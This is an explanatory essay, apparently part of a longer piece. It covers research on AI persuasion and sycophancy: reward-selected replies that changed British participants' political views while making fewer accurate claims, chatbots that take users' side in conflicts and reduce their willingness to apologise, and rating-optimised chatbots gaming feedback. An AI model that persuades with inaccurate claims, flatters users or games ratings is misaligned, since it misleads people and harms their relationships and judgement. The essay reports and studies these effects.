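Meta's advertising model, trained on past clicks, was at least supposed to influence people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots the more ambitious goal of changing people's political views. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 issues with a language model instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

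The researchers tried two ways of learning from earlier conversations. They fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues. They also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the chatbot used the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies, as on Chai's app. For two open Llama models, the results were:

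| Method | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |

The small gain from imitation could be due to chance. Using a reward model to select replies increased the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama's effect on opinions from 6 points to about 9, the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because those models' replies vary less, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

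Selection seems to have worked mainly by putting more information into the Llama models' arguments, about one extra checkable claim per conversation. Across the study, the approaches that produced the most claims also tended to persuade best, but their claims tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

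The false claims may not have persuaded anybody. When the researchers told the largest Llama to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to run the study, suggests that inaccuracies may arise when a model keeps adding claims, runs out of reliable facts and starts using weaker ones. A reward for changing minds doesn't penalise this as long as listeners can't tell the difference.

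That makes the loss of accuracy a by-product, which is not very reassuring. A listener who changes their mind after hearing ten claims, three of them false, would probably still object to being influenced this way. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive options in the study would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and that almost 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

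Ordinary product updates can have larger effects than this selection method. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, released a month before the sycophantic update, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions were probably the same size, so the difference most likely came from OpenAI's later training. Outsiders don't know what that training contained, so the comparison can't show whether user ratings contributed.

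Giving a model information about the person it was talking to, so that it could tailor its political arguments, added less than one point of persuasion. The effects faded, although 36% to 42% of the change GPT-4o produced remained a month later. The participants were paid volunteers who talked for nine minutes on average, and AISI notes that it is unclear whether people would choose such long, dense political discussions outside an experiment.

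### Why flattery gets good ratings

The persuasion study rewarded changes in opinion directly, whereas a company that trains on ratings rewards whatever people like. Much of what its model learns therefore depends on which answers people like when they ask for personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this with 2,405 Americans (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Science, 2026).

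They first found that 11 models approved of what a user had done 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

Then came three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in such a post and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The changes below compare people who got approval with those who got criticism:

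| | First imagined-conflict study | Second imagined-conflict study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Yet people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they said they were 13% more likely to return to the approving AI with similar questions.

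A friendlier tone didn't change the effect on participants' judgement. Telling them that a human had written the reply made them trust its author more, but it didn't change the effect either. They often described the approving model as objective or honest.

The real-conflict experiment exaggerates what flattery does on its own, because it had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Part of the difference in willingness to apologise may therefore come from the second version condemning people, sometimes unfairly, since nobody had established who was at fault. Most people would also rate a chatbot that always takes their side above one that always blames them, so a fairer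 test of what training would favour would compare a flattering reply with a tactful, candid one.

Even so, the direction of the preference is clear, and for the imagined conflicts it can be compared with a community verdict. A company that trained on these participants' quality ratings would reward the replies that left them less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues believe that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models this way. Their experiments measured the preference but didn't train a model on it, so the effect of such training remains an inference, though the GPT-4o update makes it plausible.

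### Would a longer view help?

OpenAI blamed its April update partly on focusing too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In August 2025, it reported that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, rather than just whether people liked an answer in the moment. The Decoder reported that OpenAI considered the real test to be whether people return to ChatGPT and feel they are making progress. OpenAI also planned to remind people to take breaks during long sessions and wanted ChatGPT to stop giving direct advice on questions such as whether to break up with a partner.

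Basing the reward on people's reactions over a longer period would discourage some of the behaviour described above. People soon tire of a chatbot that says goodbye in every message or asks questions instead of writing code. They may also tire of constant praise, as many ChatGPT users apparently did within days.

Subtler flattery could do well on both parts of OpenAI's test. The participants who were told they were right in a conflict were more inclined to come back, and many might have said the conversation had helped. Chai's and Meta's results also link people's immediate reactions to retention. So a measure based on returning users would penalise tricks that annoy people but could still reward tricks they enjoy. It would also reward a chatbot for making people more dependent on it, which a thumbs-up does less directly.

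Someone who falls out with a sister and follows a chatbot's advice not to apologise may be satisfied for months. The sister could explain what was wrong with the advice, but she doesn't rate it. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers look beyond users' short-term satisfaction to long-term social outcomes. Here, that would mean finding out whether the relationship recovered. Measuring this is slow and intrusive, and OpenAI's usual signals don't include it.

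Han and colleagues list retention and trust among the signals they would like to try next, but they warn that very long-term signals are difficult to predict from individual replies. A company that wants a usable reward is likely to choose a quicker signal that correlates with retention, as Meta did when it chose hearts.

### What developers disclose in 2026

Public statements only partly show how much user reactions count in current training. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual approach as offline, meaning that developers train models on human annotations and in simulated environments before release. It argues for learning from deployment instead, because wider use would supply a richer signal and so improve the models further.

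Among the products discussed here, Cursor's has moved furthest in that direction, and its developers have described the rewards, the timing and some of the failures. Developers of general-purpose chatbots have been vaguer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers' choices, which are annotator feedback, and *CharacterFlywheel* describes using predicted user reactions to select training data. OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback, without saying whether a thumbs-up still adds to the reward.

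To judge the risk of manipulation, an outsider would need to know that, as well as how much weight the ratings get relative to other rewards and whether training rewards a reply when the user later returns. In Meta's experiment, raising the weight on ratings from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly tripled the gain in hearts, but it also produced a chatbot that kept saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish.
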